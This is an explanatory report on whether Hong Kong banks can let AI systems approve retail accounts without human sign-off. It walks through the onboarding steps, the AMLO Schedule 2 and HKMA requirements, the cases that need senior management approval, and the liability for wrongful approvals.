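# Letting AI approve bank accounts without human sign-off: identity errors, Hong Kong rules and readiness conditions

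## How a bank account is opened and where AI can decide

Before a retail bank lets a new customer move money, it has to find out who that person is and how likely they are to misuse the account. This is legally called customer due diligence, and bankers also call it "know your customer". For decades, a member of staff did it in person by looking at the customer's identity card and face, asking some questions and signing the form. In Hong Kong, much of the work now happens on the customer's phone, and artificial intelligence (AI) does a good part of it.

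The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises Hong Kong's banks. In June 2020 the HKMA (2020) counted more than 10 banks that had launched remote account opening. In a September 2026 circular to every bank, *Remote on-boarding of individual customers* (2026), the HKMA called such systems "an integral part" of the controls against money laundering.

Whether AI should make the final decision to open an account is still open to argument. Under autonomous approval, a system that has read the card, matched the face, screened the name and rated the risk also opens the account, without a person looking at the application first. Under human sign-off, a named person with the power to refuse decides on each application. To choose between them, a bank has to know what its software already decides before that point.

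### One application, step by step

Suppose Ms Wong, a 34-year-old Hong Kong resident, applies for a current account in a bank's app on a Sunday night. Several kinds of software can handle her application. A rule is a fixed instruction that a person wrote, such as a minimum age. A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples and returns a score, such as the likelihood that an identity card is genuine. An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as gathering records and writing a recommendation.

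Rules first determine who may apply by phone. HSBC accepts new customers aged 18 to 75 through its app and sends older applicants to a branch. Ms Wong qualifies, so she photographs her identity card, and a trained text-recognition system copies the printed details into the form. At Mox, a digital bank backed by Standard Chartered, name and date of birth come from the scan with "no manual input", according to Mox's *New customers open an account*. She enters the remaining details herself, which at Mox include nationality, place of birth, tax residence, occupation, income and the purpose of the account, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Data capture produces a structured record that nobody has yet assessed.

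The next step is to check that the card is genuine, which the HKMA calls identity authentication. The HKMA's *Regtech Watch Issue No. 3* (2020), a newsletter on compliance technology, gives the detection of security features such as holograms as an example. Under the instructions in Citibank's *What is remote account opening?*, the customer takes a second photograph with the phone's light reflecting inside a marked frame, presumably because a hologram, unlike a photocopy, changes under light. A classifier then returns a score or a pass, or the app requests another picture because of glare.

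The HKMA calls the face match and the liveness check together identity matching. Ms Wong takes a selfie, and a trained face-recognition system compares it with the photograph on the card and returns a similarity score. Someone at the bank has to choose the score above which the two faces are treated as one person. Raising this threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. A second classifier estimates whether a live person, and not a picture or a mask, is in front of the camera. The HKMA wants the technology to link customer and identity "incontrovertibly", which no face matcher can do because it produces only a similarity score.

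Name screening compares Ms Wong's name with lists of people under sanctions and of politically exposed persons, meaning those who hold or held a prominent public function and their close relatives and associates. The matching is mostly done by rules that tolerate differences in spelling. In 2020 the HKMA described banks that had automated the routine part with robotic process automation, software that repeats clerical steps, and had connected their systems to news databases. The screening returns either no hits or a list of possible hits. Each possible hit has to be checked, since the person on the list may only share her name. An analyst traditionally does this, but an AI agent could collect the records and draft the conclusion.

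The risk rating is based on what Ms Wong declared and what the screening found. Either a rule-based points table or a trained classifier can produce the rating, and both output a category such as low, medium or high.

The next step is approval, where the system can open the account, refuse the application, or refer it to a person. A single rule can handle this step by opening the account if the card and the face score above their thresholds, the name has no hits and the rating is low. An agent could also assess the file and write reasons, but autonomous approval does not require one.

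A bank can restrict what a customer does with a newly opened account. In a tiered account, which the HKMA's 2026 circular recommends, the limits start low and rise as the bank learns more about the customer. According to Mox's *Visitors in Hong Kong frequently asked questions*, a visitor must first transfer at least HK$1,000 from an account in the same name at another bank, and until then some activities have a daily limit of zero. An impostor would therefore also need control of an account in that name at another bank. From the first payment, monitoring software compares transactions with known patterns of crime and produces alerts for analysts to investigate.

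### Four degrees of automation

Banks can stop the software at different points along this path.

| Degree | What the system does | What a person does before the account opens |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Reads the card, scores the face match, lists possible name hits | Weighs the facts and decides |
| Recommends | Proposes an answer, with reasons | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Approves clear cases | Opens accounts that meet set conditions, refers the rest | Decides the referred cases only |
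| Decides every case | Opens or refuses every account | Nothing |

A person still signs off on every application as long as the AI system only makes recommendations. Once the system can approve clear cases itself, some customers will get an account before anyone has reviewed their application.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working example of clear-case approval in the United States, where AI agents check applicants for a consumer credit product. A coordinating agent has other agents verify the identity document, fetch credit-bureau data, look up the policy on bank payments and determine whether the applicant needs further verification. It then issues a pass, a referral or a rejection. About four in five cases finished the same day with no reviewer. The rest went to people and took up to a week. The older process, which used rules and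 manual work to handle roughly 100 cases a day, took a median of two to three days.

In their model, the software takes time *L*, a share *p* of cases ends there, and the rest wait a further time *W* for a person, so the average wait is *L* + (1 − *p*)*W*. If one case in five is referred and waits a full week, referrals alone add 1.4 days to the average. The referral rate therefore affects the average far more than the software's speed does. The authors are consultants reporting on their own deployment, and they tabulate results for speed and the audit trail but not how many of the automatic passes were mistakes.

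An AI system that decides every application will also reject some people. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, tells the public in *What if the Application is Rejected?* that banks should generally give reasons for a rejection and that the applicant can ask for a re-examination. Wrongful rejections therefore tend to come to light because applicants complain, whereas a fraudster whom the bank wrongly approves has no reason to complain.

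### What an approval contains

Approving Ms Wong's account involves three judgments: that she is who she claims to be, that the risk she poses is acceptable, and that the legal checks are complete.

The applicant's identity is a question of fact. The document check, face match and liveness check help establish it, and a bank can measure how often these checks are wrong.

Acceptable risk, by contrast, depends on how much risk the bank is willing to carry. In guidance on small-business customers, the HKMA (2019) told banks that a risk-based approach is not expected to achieve a "zero failure" outcome at this stage, and that they should continue the assessment as new information arrives. Some bad customers will get in whether a person or an automatic system approves accounts. The bank has to decide how many it can tolerate and how soon it would find them.

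Completeness is the easiest thing to check automatically. A rule can confirm that every check the statute requires has a result on file, but it cannot determine whether those results are reliable.

Mule accounts, which are used to receive or move criminal money, show most clearly that verifying a customer's identity is a different judgment from deciding whether to accept them. The holder is often a real person who sells or lends the account. In these cases the card is genuine, the face matches and the file is complete, so better face recognition would not stop the bank from accepting a customer it should have refused. A bank therefore need not automate every judgment to the same degree. It could let software verify identity and have a person review any applicant whose risk rating is not low.

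People can also approve at two levels: the individual case, such as Ms Wong's application, and the policy by which the bank decides cases. The policy sets who may apply by phone, what score counts as a face match, which name hits the system may dismiss and what limits a new account carries. A committee can approve the policy once, and thousands of accounts can then open under it. A bank can therefore stop having people approve each case while still having them approve the policy.

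In the American deployment, a person had to approve each new version of a policy document before the agents could use it, and the system recorded which version it had applied to each case. Guda and colleagues added this approval step after an outdated policy led the agents to demand unnecessary checks. In Hong Kong, the "active senior management oversight" that the HKMA asks for in its 2026 circular also applies at the level of the policy and the system.

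Case approval can catch problems that policy approval misses, because a committee that sets a threshold never sees Ms Wong's selfie. The HKMA's *Key observations and good practices in AML/CFT control measures* (2020), a review of early remote account opening, found manual checks useful for noticing things the AI could not detect, such as an unusual background or facial expression. But a reviewer looking at one file cannot see that a threshold is letting through too many bad applications across the bank. Someone has to look at the policy and its results together to notice that.

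### The arguments over sign-off

The case for removing sign-off comes mostly from banks, which advertise speed. HSBC offers an account in under five minutes and Mox in as little as three, while ZA Bank, another digital bank, offers a five-minute opening and round-the-clock service. A reviewer who starts work on Monday morning cannot give Ms Wong that on a Sunday night, and a night shift costs money. Software also applies the same rule to the same facts every time, whereas two reviewers may differ. *Artificial Intelligence in Banking* (2020), from the Hong Kong research institute HKIMR, drew on a 2019 HKMA survey in which 89% of retail banks reported that AI had achieved their aim of cutting costs, and 94% their aim of better customer checks and money-laundering surveillance. These are the banks' own assessments of AI in general. Their enthusiasm has lasted. Leung (2026), in *HSBC bets on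 HK beyond new AI institute*, reported that HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, counts a rethink of customer due diligence among the bank's aims for AI. Banks can get much of the gain while keeping sign-off, however, because the software has done most of the work by then. Removing sign-off also saves the reviewer's time and the applicant's wait for the review.

The reasons for caution come largely from the HKMA, which also promotes the technology and has argued that, with proper safeguards, remote opening need be no riskier than a branch visit. One reason is the scale of error, since a badly chosen threshold lets in every similar applicant until somebody notices, whereas a careless reviewer gets one file wrong at a time. Organised criminals can exploit this, and the HKMA's 2020 review already listed "the scalability of fraudulent on-line applications" as a weakness of the remote channel.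 Its 2026 circular warns that AI-driven automation and deepfakes have increased the potential for impersonation and networks of mule accounts. *Banking Stability*, a chapter of the HKMA's annual report for 2025, places reducing mule accounts among its highest priorities. The other reason is accountability. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in October 2026 that new HKMA guidance on AI calls for clear ownership and human oversight throughout a system's life. The HKMA has gone further on generative AI. In *Opening remarks*, delivered to a conference in April 2025, the HKMA's Darryl Chan told banks to keep a "human-in-the-loop" during early deployment. This applies directly to language-model agents and much less to a face matcher. Who should answer for an agent's decisions is still under discussion, and The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026) reported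 a consultation on it that November.

### What Hong Kong's banks disclose

The best public evidence on current practice is the HKMA's 2020 review, which the 2026 circular keeps in force. At some of the banks reviewed, staff checked applications before the account opened. Others used what the industry calls straight-through opening, in which the account opened first and staff checked the selfie, identity card and liveness result soon afterwards. Until then, the bank restricted the account, for example by limiting transfers out. Autonomous approval, in the sense that no person checks the application first, has therefore existed in Hong Kong since at least 2020.

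In the early stages, banks generally checked every application by hand, before or after opening the account, and planned to check smaller samples as the technology proved reliable. They also started with lower-risk customers or limited services. Some did not accept higher-risk customers remotely, and others added a video or phone call for applicants with some higher-risk characteristics. The HKMA did not name the banks or give the share that used each method, and the samples may have become much smaller in the six years since.

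Individual banks reveal less, though WeLab Bank, a digital bank, comes closest to an answer. It explains in *Why is my application under further review?* that "sometimes we would require additional manual review", usually for one or two business days. This most naturally means that other applications pass with no person involved, but "additional" could also mean a second human review. The statement also covers credit applications as well as accounts.

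Among the conventional banks, Standard Chartered gives the most detail. According to its *Mobile Account Opening FAQs*, applicants learn the outcome within two working days, and some may have to visit a branch after an "internal review". Customers can withdraw cash and make transfers only after "account validation", within three working days of opening. This looks very much like the arrangement in the HKMA's review in which accounts are opened first and checked later, but the bank does not specify whether a person or a system does the validating. Citibank tells customers that the account will be ready about 10 minutes after they complete the application, but does not explain who or what approves it.

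HSBC, Mox and ZA Bank advertise how many minutes it takes to open an account, but they don't describe how they approve it either. A person is unlikely to read every file if accounts open that fast at any hour, so automatic approval of clear cases is probably common. This is an inference from marketing claims, and the advertised time may cover only filling in the form. No Hong Kong bank appears to publish the share of accounts it opens automatically, or how many of those it later closes for fraud.

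Banks seem to have first used AI agents for account opening in private banking, which has fewer customers and more paperwork for each one. The Standard's *OCBC seeks to accelerate wealth client onboarding with agentic AI* describes a platform that helps relationship managers at Bank of Singapore with due diligence on wealthy clients. Its Hong Kong office is among those using it. The bank expects the platform to cut account opening from more than 30 business days to 15, and about 50 clients had gone through it by July 2026.

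## What Hong Kong law requires before an account opens

Hong Kong law requires a bank to complete certain checks before it opens an account, and for a few kinds of customer it also requires the bank's senior management to approve the relationship. For everyone else, the bank can choose whether a person or software approves the account. A bank that wants to remove human sign-off therefore has to know which kinds of customer need senior management's approval and recognise them when they apply.

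### The statute and the HKMA's guideline

Section 5 of the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing (Financial Institutions) Ordinance* (AMLO, 2011) requires banks to carry out the customer checks in Schedule 2. The schedule has its own section numbers, so bankers who say "section 15" in this context mean section 15 of Schedule 2.

In practice, banks work from the HKMA's *Guideline on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Financing of Terrorism (For Authorized Institutions)* (2023), which restates Schedule 2 and adds the HKMA's own requirements. The current version took effect on 1 June 2023 (HKMA, 2023), and the HKMA's online list of circulars showed no later amendment as of July 2026.

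In the guideline, both "must" and "should" mean that a step is mandatory. Failing to follow a provision does not by itself make a bank liable, but a court hearing a case under the AMLO must take any relevant provision into account, and so must the HKMA when it considers whether a bank has broken Schedule 2.

In December 2022 the legislature amended the AMLO to redefine politically exposed persons, give banks more discretion over those who have left office, and clarify the use of recognised digital identification, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The guideline reflects those changes. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists 15 May 2026 as the date of the latest amendment, so a bank should check the wording of any section in the consolidated ordinance before relying on it.

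### Four checks before the account opens

Section 2 contains four customer due diligence measures:

- The bank must identify the customer and verify the identity from a reliable and independent source.
- It must identify any beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer or for whom the customer is acting, and take reasonable measures to verify who that is.
- It must find out the purpose of the account, unless the purpose is obvious.
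- If someone else applies on the customer's behalf, it must verify that person's identity and authority.

For Ms Wong, this means little paperwork. Under the HKMA's guideline, the bank collects her full name, date of birth, nationality, identity card number and home address. It verifies her name, date of birth and card number against a document that normally carries her photograph, but need not verify her address for this purpose. Banks may simplify checks when the risk is low, but the HKMA's examples of lower-risk customers are public bodies, listed companies, financial institutions and authorised investment funds. An ordinary individual should expect all four measures, where they apply.

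The rule on beneficial owners comes closest to addressing mule accounts. A bank may normally assume that an individual is acting for herself, but it must make enquiries if there are signs that she is acting for someone else. A student who has agreed to sell his account to a gang is arguably acting for someone else, but the bank's duty begins only when it notices a sign. The rule does not specify whether a clerk or a program should watch for signs.

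The bank must also assess how likely the customer is to launder money or finance terrorism. This assessment determines how thorough the checks are, and the HKMA expects it to support the decision on whether to accept the customer. The guideline doesn't describe the approval in more detail, and it identifies only "the bank" as the decision-maker.

The same is true of sections 2 and 3 generally. The duties fall on the institution, and no named officer has to perform a check or be satisfied with its result. The HKMA specifies staff only when the customer is physically present, in which case the bank's staff should generally see the original identity document. For remote customers, the HKMA asks for technology and doesn't require a person to look at the document, which is slightly odd because impersonation is easier online.

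### What counts as finished

Under section 3, the bank must carry out its checks before it establishes a business relationship, which for a current account means before the account opens. As an exception, the bank may verify identity afterwards if it can manage the risk, the delay is necessary to avoid interrupting normal business, and it finishes as soon as reasonably practicable. The HKMA's examples are a securities trade that cannot wait and a life insurance policy whose beneficiary the insurer verifies before paying out, neither of which is much like a current account.

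A bank that uses the exception must limit what the customer can do until verification is complete. During that time, the customer may not pay third parties from the account unless several conditions are met, including senior management's approval of the transaction. The bank should generally finish verification within 30 working days or suspend the relationship, and it should end the relationship if verification is still incomplete after 120 working days.

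This matters for the Hong Kong banks that open an account first and have staff check it afterwards. If the software has already verified the customer, the bank has complied with section 3 by the time the account opens, and the staff check is quality control. But if verification is complete only after the staff check, the bank is using the exception and has to explain why it was necessary to open the account first. Customers' preference for speed seems a weak explanation compared with the HKMA's examples. A bank that wants autonomous approval should therefore be ready to defend the software's result as complete verification without a staff check.

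If the bank cannot complete the checks, it must not open the account, and no manager can approve an exception. It must also consider whether the failure is suspicious enough to report to the Joint Financial Intelligence Unit, which receives reports of suspected money laundering. The HKMA does require a person to oversee that decision, and each bank must appoint a senior member of staff to do so as its money laundering reporting officer. A system that refuses applicants automatically therefore still needs a way to refer suspicious ones to that officer. Its refusal messages also need careful wording, because telling an applicant about such a report can be a criminal offence.

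### Customers who never visit a branch

When a customer is not physically present, Section 9 also requires the bank to do at least one of three things: verify the customer's identity from an additional document or source, take supplementary measures to verify what the customer has supplied, or make sure that the first payment goes through an account in the customer's name at another bank in Hong Kong or in a jurisdiction with comparable rules and supervision. Mox appears to use the payment option when it requires visitors to first transfer HK$1,000 from their own account elsewhere.

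The HKMA's examples of supplementary measures are having an independent person certify the documents, checking the data against reliable databases, and using appropriate technology. Only certification involves a human, and it is optional. The bank must be able to show the HKMA that whatever it chooses adequately guards against impersonation.

Under section 9(2), a bank can skip the additional measures in section 9 if it verifies a customer through iAM Smart, the government's digital identity. The government launched iAM Smart in December 2020 to give all Hong Kong residents a single identity for online transactions. The HKMA recognises it as a reliable and independent source for verifying individuals, and may later recognise similar systems run by other governments.

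Before the current guideline, the HKMA's *Remote on-boarding and iAM Smart* (2021) stated that iAM Smart was acceptable for opening accounts remotely. It also referred banks to industry guidance on record-keeping, under which a bank can keep the authentication result and verified identity card data from iAM Smart and does not need a separate copy of a document solely for its records. The HKMA withdrew the circular in September 2026, but this does not appear to have weakened iAM Smart's position, because the current guideline recognises it. The industry's FAQs, which the HKMA and the Hong Kong Association of Banks revised in December 2024, also cover its use, according to the law firm Timothy Loh LLP.

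iAM Smart gives a bank considering autonomous approval the strongest legal basis for verifying identity, because the HKMA has recognised it by name and the bank does not have to rely on its own reading of a photographed card. It does not establish the customer's risk, since someone with a valid government identity can still be a politically exposed person or a money mule.

### Where senior management must approve

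Two sections of Schedule 2 require a bank to get approval from its senior management before it establishes certain customer relationships. Section 15 covers relationships that present a high risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, and section 10 covers politically exposed persons from outside Hong Kong. Neither software nor an ordinary reviewer could give this approval. Both sections also apply to existing customers, so a bank that learns after opening an account that the customer is high-risk or politically exposed must get the same approval to keep it.

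**High-risk customers.** Section 15 covers situations that by their nature may present a high risk, and any others the HKMA specifies in a written notice. The HKMA's examples of higher-risk factors include an unexplained distance between the customer and the bank, a cash-intensive business, frequent payments from unconnected third parties, and links to countries under sanctions or with serious corruption. If the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international standard-setter on money laundering, calls for enhanced checks on customers from a country, banks must also apply them.

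The legality of autonomous approval depends heavily on whether applying by phone is in itself a high-risk situation. If it were, senior managers would have to approve every remote application. In 2012, the FATF listed relationships without face-to-face contact among its examples of high risk. In 2020, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it clarified that the list was only illustrative and that such relationships may carry a standard or even lower risk with good digital identification. The HKMA's list of higher-risk factors does not include remote opening. Hong Kong instead addresses the added danger of impersonation through section 9, which does not require anyone's approval.

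**Politically exposed persons from outside Hong Kong.** The HKMA's *Smart Tips on the Treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2026) confirms that senior management must approve a relationship with a current office-holder, whatever the level of risk. The bank must also take reasonable steps to establish where the person's wealth and funds come from.

The definition covers heads of state, senior politicians, senior government, judicial and military officials, senior executives of state-owned corporations and important party officials, but excludes middle-ranking and junior officials. It refers to any place outside Hong Kong, so its wording would include senior officials in mainland China. It also covers an office-holder's close business associates, spouse, partner, parents and children, and the children's spouses and partners. If Ms Wong's father were a senior official in Beijing, her current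 account would need senior management's approval, whatever her own job.

**Politically exposed persons in Hong Kong and in international organisations.** The HKMA wants banks to treat these people as regular customers unless the overall risk is high. In its example, a Legislative Council member who applied for a mortgage went through the standard checks because the bank found nothing else of concern. A bank could therefore open a legislator's account automatically. If the bank rates the relationship as high-risk, senior management must approve it.

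**People who have left office.** A bank may stop applying the special measures to a former office-holder who no longer presents a high risk. It has to assess how much influence the person still has, how senior the old position was, and whether the old and new jobs are connected. The HKMA does not accept a decision based only on a fixed time limit, so a rule that clears everyone five years after leaving office would not comply. Neither Schedule 2 nor the guideline specifies who should make the assessment.

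On the better reading of the guideline, senior managers must consider each high-risk customer individually to satisfy sections 10 and 15. Approving a policy in advance and letting the system apply it would probably not be enough. The HKMA separately requires senior management to approve the bank's anti-money-laundering systems as a whole, and if that approval also covered each high-risk customer, the requirement to obtain approval for "a business relationship" would add nothing. AI can still prepare the file. The HKMA's covering letter to banks, *Guidance on risk-based AML/CFT controls for politically exposed persons* (2026), supports the use of AI in these reviews and mentions a recent workshop on using generative AI to establish customers' source of wealth. The HKMA plans to examine banks' treatment of politically exposed persons later in 2026.

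A more serious difficulty is that software usually decides which applicants reach the managers. Section 15 applies to high-risk relationships, and the bank's system produces the risk rating. Section 10 applies once the bank knows that a customer is politically exposed, which it generally learns from a screening match. If the system rates the risk too low or the screening misses a match, the account opens without a manager's approval and nobody knows the law required it.

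Section 19 of Schedule 2 partly addresses this by requiring banks to have effective procedures for finding politically exposed persons from outside Hong Kong. The HKMA adds that banks should not rely solely on what customers declare, and that a commercial database can supplement questions about occupation and employer but not replace them. A fully automatic process would therefore have to ask those questions and use the answers. If an applicant enters "civil servant", for example, the bank has reason to ask how senior she is, even if her name produces no database matches.

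### Records and outside suppliers

Under section 20, a bank must keep records of its customer risk assessments. The HKMA expects these records to show how the bank assessed the risk and why the extent of its checks was appropriate. A stored label reading "low" would hardly show this, so the bank would probably need to keep the inputs, the result and the version of the rule or model that produced it. The duty to keep records also covers human decisions, though a human reviewer can try to recall her reasons.

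Many banks buy their document and face checks from technology companies, but a bank can treat such a company as having done the due diligence only if it qualifies as an intermediary under section 18. That section allows a bank to rely on an intermediary for any part of the four measures. The intermediary must belong to one of the listed groups, such as other financial institutions, accountants, lawyers, estate agents and trust companies, and it usually has its own relationship with the customer. It must agree in writing, hand over the customer's information immediately, and supply documents on request. If it holds the records, it must undertake to keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves the bank.

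Section 18 does not apply to a software supplier that follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control, because the HKMA treats such a company as an outsourced provider. The bank remains responsible for meeting the requirements whether or not section 18 applies, but this does not settle who inside the bank should answer for a mistake.

### The 2026 circular on remote opening

The guideline applies to every channel. The HKMA most recently set out its expectations for remote account opening in a circular of 3 September 2026, which replaced the 2019 and 2021 circulars on the subject. It sent the new circular to all banks and to licensed operators of stored-value facilities, such as electronic wallets.

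The HKMA's new circular keeps the two principles from its 2019 circular, identity authentication and identity matching. It omits the earlier examples of suitable technology for each, which leaves banks freer to change methods as forgeries improve.

The requirement to link customer and identity "incontrovertibly" also dates from 2019, when some banks were already opening accounts remotely with the HKMA's support. It is therefore unlikely to ban every technology that can make a mistake, since that would rule out all of them. A more workable reading is that a bank should not accept a doubtful match. The HKMA does not define "incontrovertibly" by an error rate, so each bank has to choose a threshold and justify it. A human reviewer would not meet the literal standard either, because someone comparing two photographs can also be wrong.

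In 2019 the HKMA expected the technology to be at least as robust as in-person checks by staff. That gave banks a useful benchmark, because they could compare the software's errors with those of their own branch staff. The HKMA dropped this benchmark from the 2026 circular and instead wants remote systems under "a continual program of updates and recalibration", informed by what it and the police share about criminals' latest methods.

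This looks like a tougher standard, at least for identity. A bank could have shown in 2022 that its face matcher outperformed its clerks and still be vulnerable in 2026 to a kind of deepfake that nobody had used four years earlier. The comparison with staff still helps a bank decide whether to remove sign-off, but it doesn't show whether the system withstands current attacks, which is what the HKMA now asks.

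The 2019 circular also required a risk assessment before launch. The new circular does not repeat this, but the guideline still requires banks to assess the risks of new technologies and business practices before introducing them. Removing human sign-off from an existing process would presumably count as a new practice, so a bank should assess the risks first, even if the software stays the same.

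The circular recommends tiered accounts but does not require them. A bank that offers them still cannot delay the checks, because section 3 applies to every account, even one with a daily limit of HK$100.

Finally, the HKMA told every bank to conduct a comprehensive review of its remote account-opening systems and their oversight, taking into account the latest intelligence on fraud. The circular sets no deadline and does not instruct banks to submit the results. A bank considering removing human sign-off can use the review to examine that decision, and one that has already removed it must check whether its reasons still hold.

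The circular neither requires nor waives human sign-off. The HKMA asks for senior management oversight, but not of individual applications. Banks can reasonably take some comfort from this, because a circular about deepfakes and mule networks at scale would have been a natural place to require a person to look at every application. The HKMA also left in force its 2020 review, which described accounts opening before staff had checked them.

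For an ordinary applicant, AI approval without human sign-off is lawful in Hong Kong, but the bank is responsible for the outcome. If a bank removed sign-off and then opened accounts for a series of impostors, it could not cite the circular as permission. It would have to show that its measures adequately guarded against impersonation, and the HKMA's separate guidance on AI governance would also be relevant.

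### Which applicants need a person's approval

The section numbers in the table are those of Schedule 2. The four checks in section 2 apply to every applicant listed.

| Applicant | Legal requirement | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk, applying in a branch | Checks before opening (sections 2 and 3); staff generally see the original identity document | No, though staff handle the document |
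| Standard risk, applying by phone with a photographed document | At least one additional measure (section 9(1)) and the HKMA's two principles | No |
| Standard risk, verified through iAM Smart | No additional measure (section 9(2)) | No |
| High-risk by the bank's assessment or under an HKMA notice | Enhanced checks (section 15) | Yes, senior management |
| From a country for which the FATF calls for enhanced checks | Enhanced checks in proportion to the risk (section 15) | Yes, senior management, if the relationship is high-risk |
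| Current office-holder outside Hong Kong, or a family member or close associate | Source of wealth and funds; enhanced monitoring (sections 5 and 10) | Yes, senior management, at any level of risk |
| Former office-holder outside Hong Kong whom the bank no longer considers high-risk | Individual risk assessment (section 10(3)) | No; the rules do not specify who makes the assessment |
| Politically exposed person in Hong Kong or an international organisation, not high-risk | Standard checks | No |
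| Politically exposed person in Hong Kong or an international organisation, high-risk | Source of wealth and funds; enhanced monitoring (sections 5 and 15) | Yes, senior management |
| Identity not yet verified, under the exception for delay | Limits on use and a deadline (section 3) | Not for the opening on that ground alone; senior management must approve any permitted payment to a third party |
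| Checks that the bank cannot complete | No account (section 3(4)) | Nobody may approve |

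## Who answers when the system approves the wrong customer

Suppose an impostor applies in Ms Wong's name with a forged identity card and a face-swapped video, and the bank's software opens the account. Over the next two weeks, victims of an online fraud pay HK$2 million into it and the impostor moves the money on. The bank has to answer to the HKMA for the approval, just as it would if a clerk had made it. Under the AMLO, its managers and staff face prosecution only if they knew the bank was breaking the law or if they meant to deceive. The software supplier answers mainly to the bank, under their contract.

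However, the approval may not be a breach. Schedule 2 of the AMLO requires a bank to carry out certain checks and to take all reasonable measures to prevent breaches and reduce the risk of money laundering, but it does not require the bank to be right every time. A bank would have a respectable defence if it had kept its software up to date and met a kind of forgery nobody had seen before, but not if its face matcher had accepted the same forgery for six months. The HKMA would therefore have to examine the system that approved Ms Wong as well as her file.

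### Offences and penalties under the AMLO

Section 5 of the AMLO makes it an offence for a bank to break certain provisions of Schedule 2 knowingly or with intent to defraud the regulator. Employees and managers also commit an offence if they cause or permit the breach with the same knowledge or intent. Section 21 allows the HKMA to discipline the bank without having to prove what anyone knew or intended.

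| Who is liable | What the authorities must show about the state of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (offence) | It knew it was breaking the provision | HK$1 million fine and 2 years in prison |
| Bank (offence) | It intended to defraud the HKMA | HK$1 million fine and 7 years in prison |
| Employee or manager (offence) | They knowingly caused or permitted the breach | HK$1 million fine and 2 years in prison |
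| Employee or manager (offence) | They caused or permitted it with intent to defraud the bank or the HKMA | HK$1 million fine and 7 years in prison |
| Bank (disciplinary action) | Nothing | HK$10 million, or three times the profit gained or costs avoided, whichever is greater |

The maximum criminal penalties apply to trials on indictment, and magistrates can impose only lower penalties. A company cannot go to prison, so the bank's criminal penalty is a fine. The HKMA can also discipline the bank by reprimanding it publicly and ordering it to fix the problem.

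Most wrong approvals would not lead to a prosecution, because the offence requires the bank to have breached the rules "knowingly". Software doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that people senior enough to represent the bank knew about the breach. An approval that nobody at the bank knew was wrong would not meet that test.

The legal position changes once someone inside the bank has documented the fault. If the testing team reports in March that the face matcher accepts a known type of deepfake, and the head of account opening leaves it running until June to meet a sales target, she has arguably knowingly permitted a breach. That would be much harder to argue against a tired reviewer who missed a forged hologram.

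Not testing the software would be a poor way for a manager to limit the bank's liability. The HKMA can penalise the bank without proving that it knowingly broke the rules, and a bank that had not tested its software would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable measures.

The alternative maximum in section 21 could also matter for automation. If a bank saved HK$20 million by omitting a legally required check, the ceiling would rise to HK$60 million. Savings on reviewers would not count by themselves if the bank removed sign-off lawfully, because it would have avoided no required cost. They might count if the HKMA found that the software had never completed verification and that the reviewers had been doing the part the law required.

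These penalties don't compensate the fraud victims, who would need to bring a separate claim. The risks also continue after the account opens. Under the Organized and Serious Crimes Ordinance, a person who deals with property they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, comes from serious crime can face up to 14 years in prison. So an analyst who realises that fraud victims are paying into the account, but lets the money leave without reporting it, is in more legal danger than whoever set the face-match threshold.

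### The board, the manager, the employee and the vendor

The HKMA has held boards responsible for AI since at least November 2019, when it issued its *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) after a survey found banks extending AI from chatbots to internal operations and fraud control. In the Chinese text, *應用人工智能的高層次原則* (2019), the first principle holds the board and senior management responsible for every decision an AI application makes, even if the application learns by itself and decides automatically for the bank. It also requires the bank to define the roles of its three lines of defence, usually the business unit that runs the system, the risk and compliance staff who challenge it, and the internal auditors who check both.

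Responsibility in this sense does not make a director personally liable for the impostor's account, because the HKMA can impose section 21 penalties only on the institution, and the individual offences require knowledge or intent. However, directors and the chief executive need the HKMA's consent to hold office under the Banking Ordinance, and the HKMA can withdraw that consent if they are no longer fit and proper. It would be more likely to do so over years of neglect than over one wrongly approved account.

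Below the board, responsibility is less clear. The HKMA's anti-money-laundering guideline requires a senior compliance officer with overall responsibility for the bank's controls, but several managers influence how automatic approval works. The technology department may set the face-match threshold, compliance may write the acceptance policy, and the retail business may have a target for new accounts. If an impostor gets through, each can blame the others. A bank that removes human sign-off should therefore name one manager who is accountable for automatic approvals and can switch them off.

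Under human sign-off, a reviewer who carelessly approves an impostor commits no offence under section 5 of the AMLO, because carelessness is not knowledge. She may lose her bonus or her job, but the HKMA still penalises the bank. Taking her out of the process therefore removes a check, but not a person who was likely to bear legal liability. This makes the need for somebody to be answerable a weak reason, under Hong Kong law, to keep human sign-off. A better reason would be that reviewers catch forgeries, but whether they do is a question for evidence about reviewers.

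Selling face-matching software to a financial institution does not make the supplier one, so the HKMA cannot fine the supplier under section 21. Section 5 also covers people "employed to work for" a financial institution, which might include a vendor's engineer who works inside the bank, but he would be liable only if he acted knowingly or with intent to defraud. In practice, the bank's remedy is a contract claim, for example if the face matcher missed a promised error rate. Such contracts often cap the supplier's liability, and a court might not let the bank pass on a regulatory penalty at all. Before it signs, the bank should therefore secure access to test results, prompt notice of newly discovered attacks, and the right to investigate individual decisions.

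### What the HKMA has penalised

In July 2024 the HKMA reprimanded DBS Bank (Hong Kong) and fined it HK$10 million for breaches of the AMLO between 2012 and 2019. The bank had failed to monitor some customer relationships properly, carry out enhanced checks in some high-risk situations, and keep some required records. Many of these control failures came after the customer had joined the bank.

An older case is closer to account opening. In April 2017 the HKMA fined the Hong Kong branch of Coutts, a private bank, HK$7 million over its treatment of politically exposed persons. The branch's procedures for identifying these customers were ineffective, and it lacked senior management's approval for some of the relationships. An automatic system that misses a name match would fail in the same way. The case suggests that a bank cannot excuse a missing approval by showing that it didn't know approval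 was needed, if its own procedures were the reason it didn't know.

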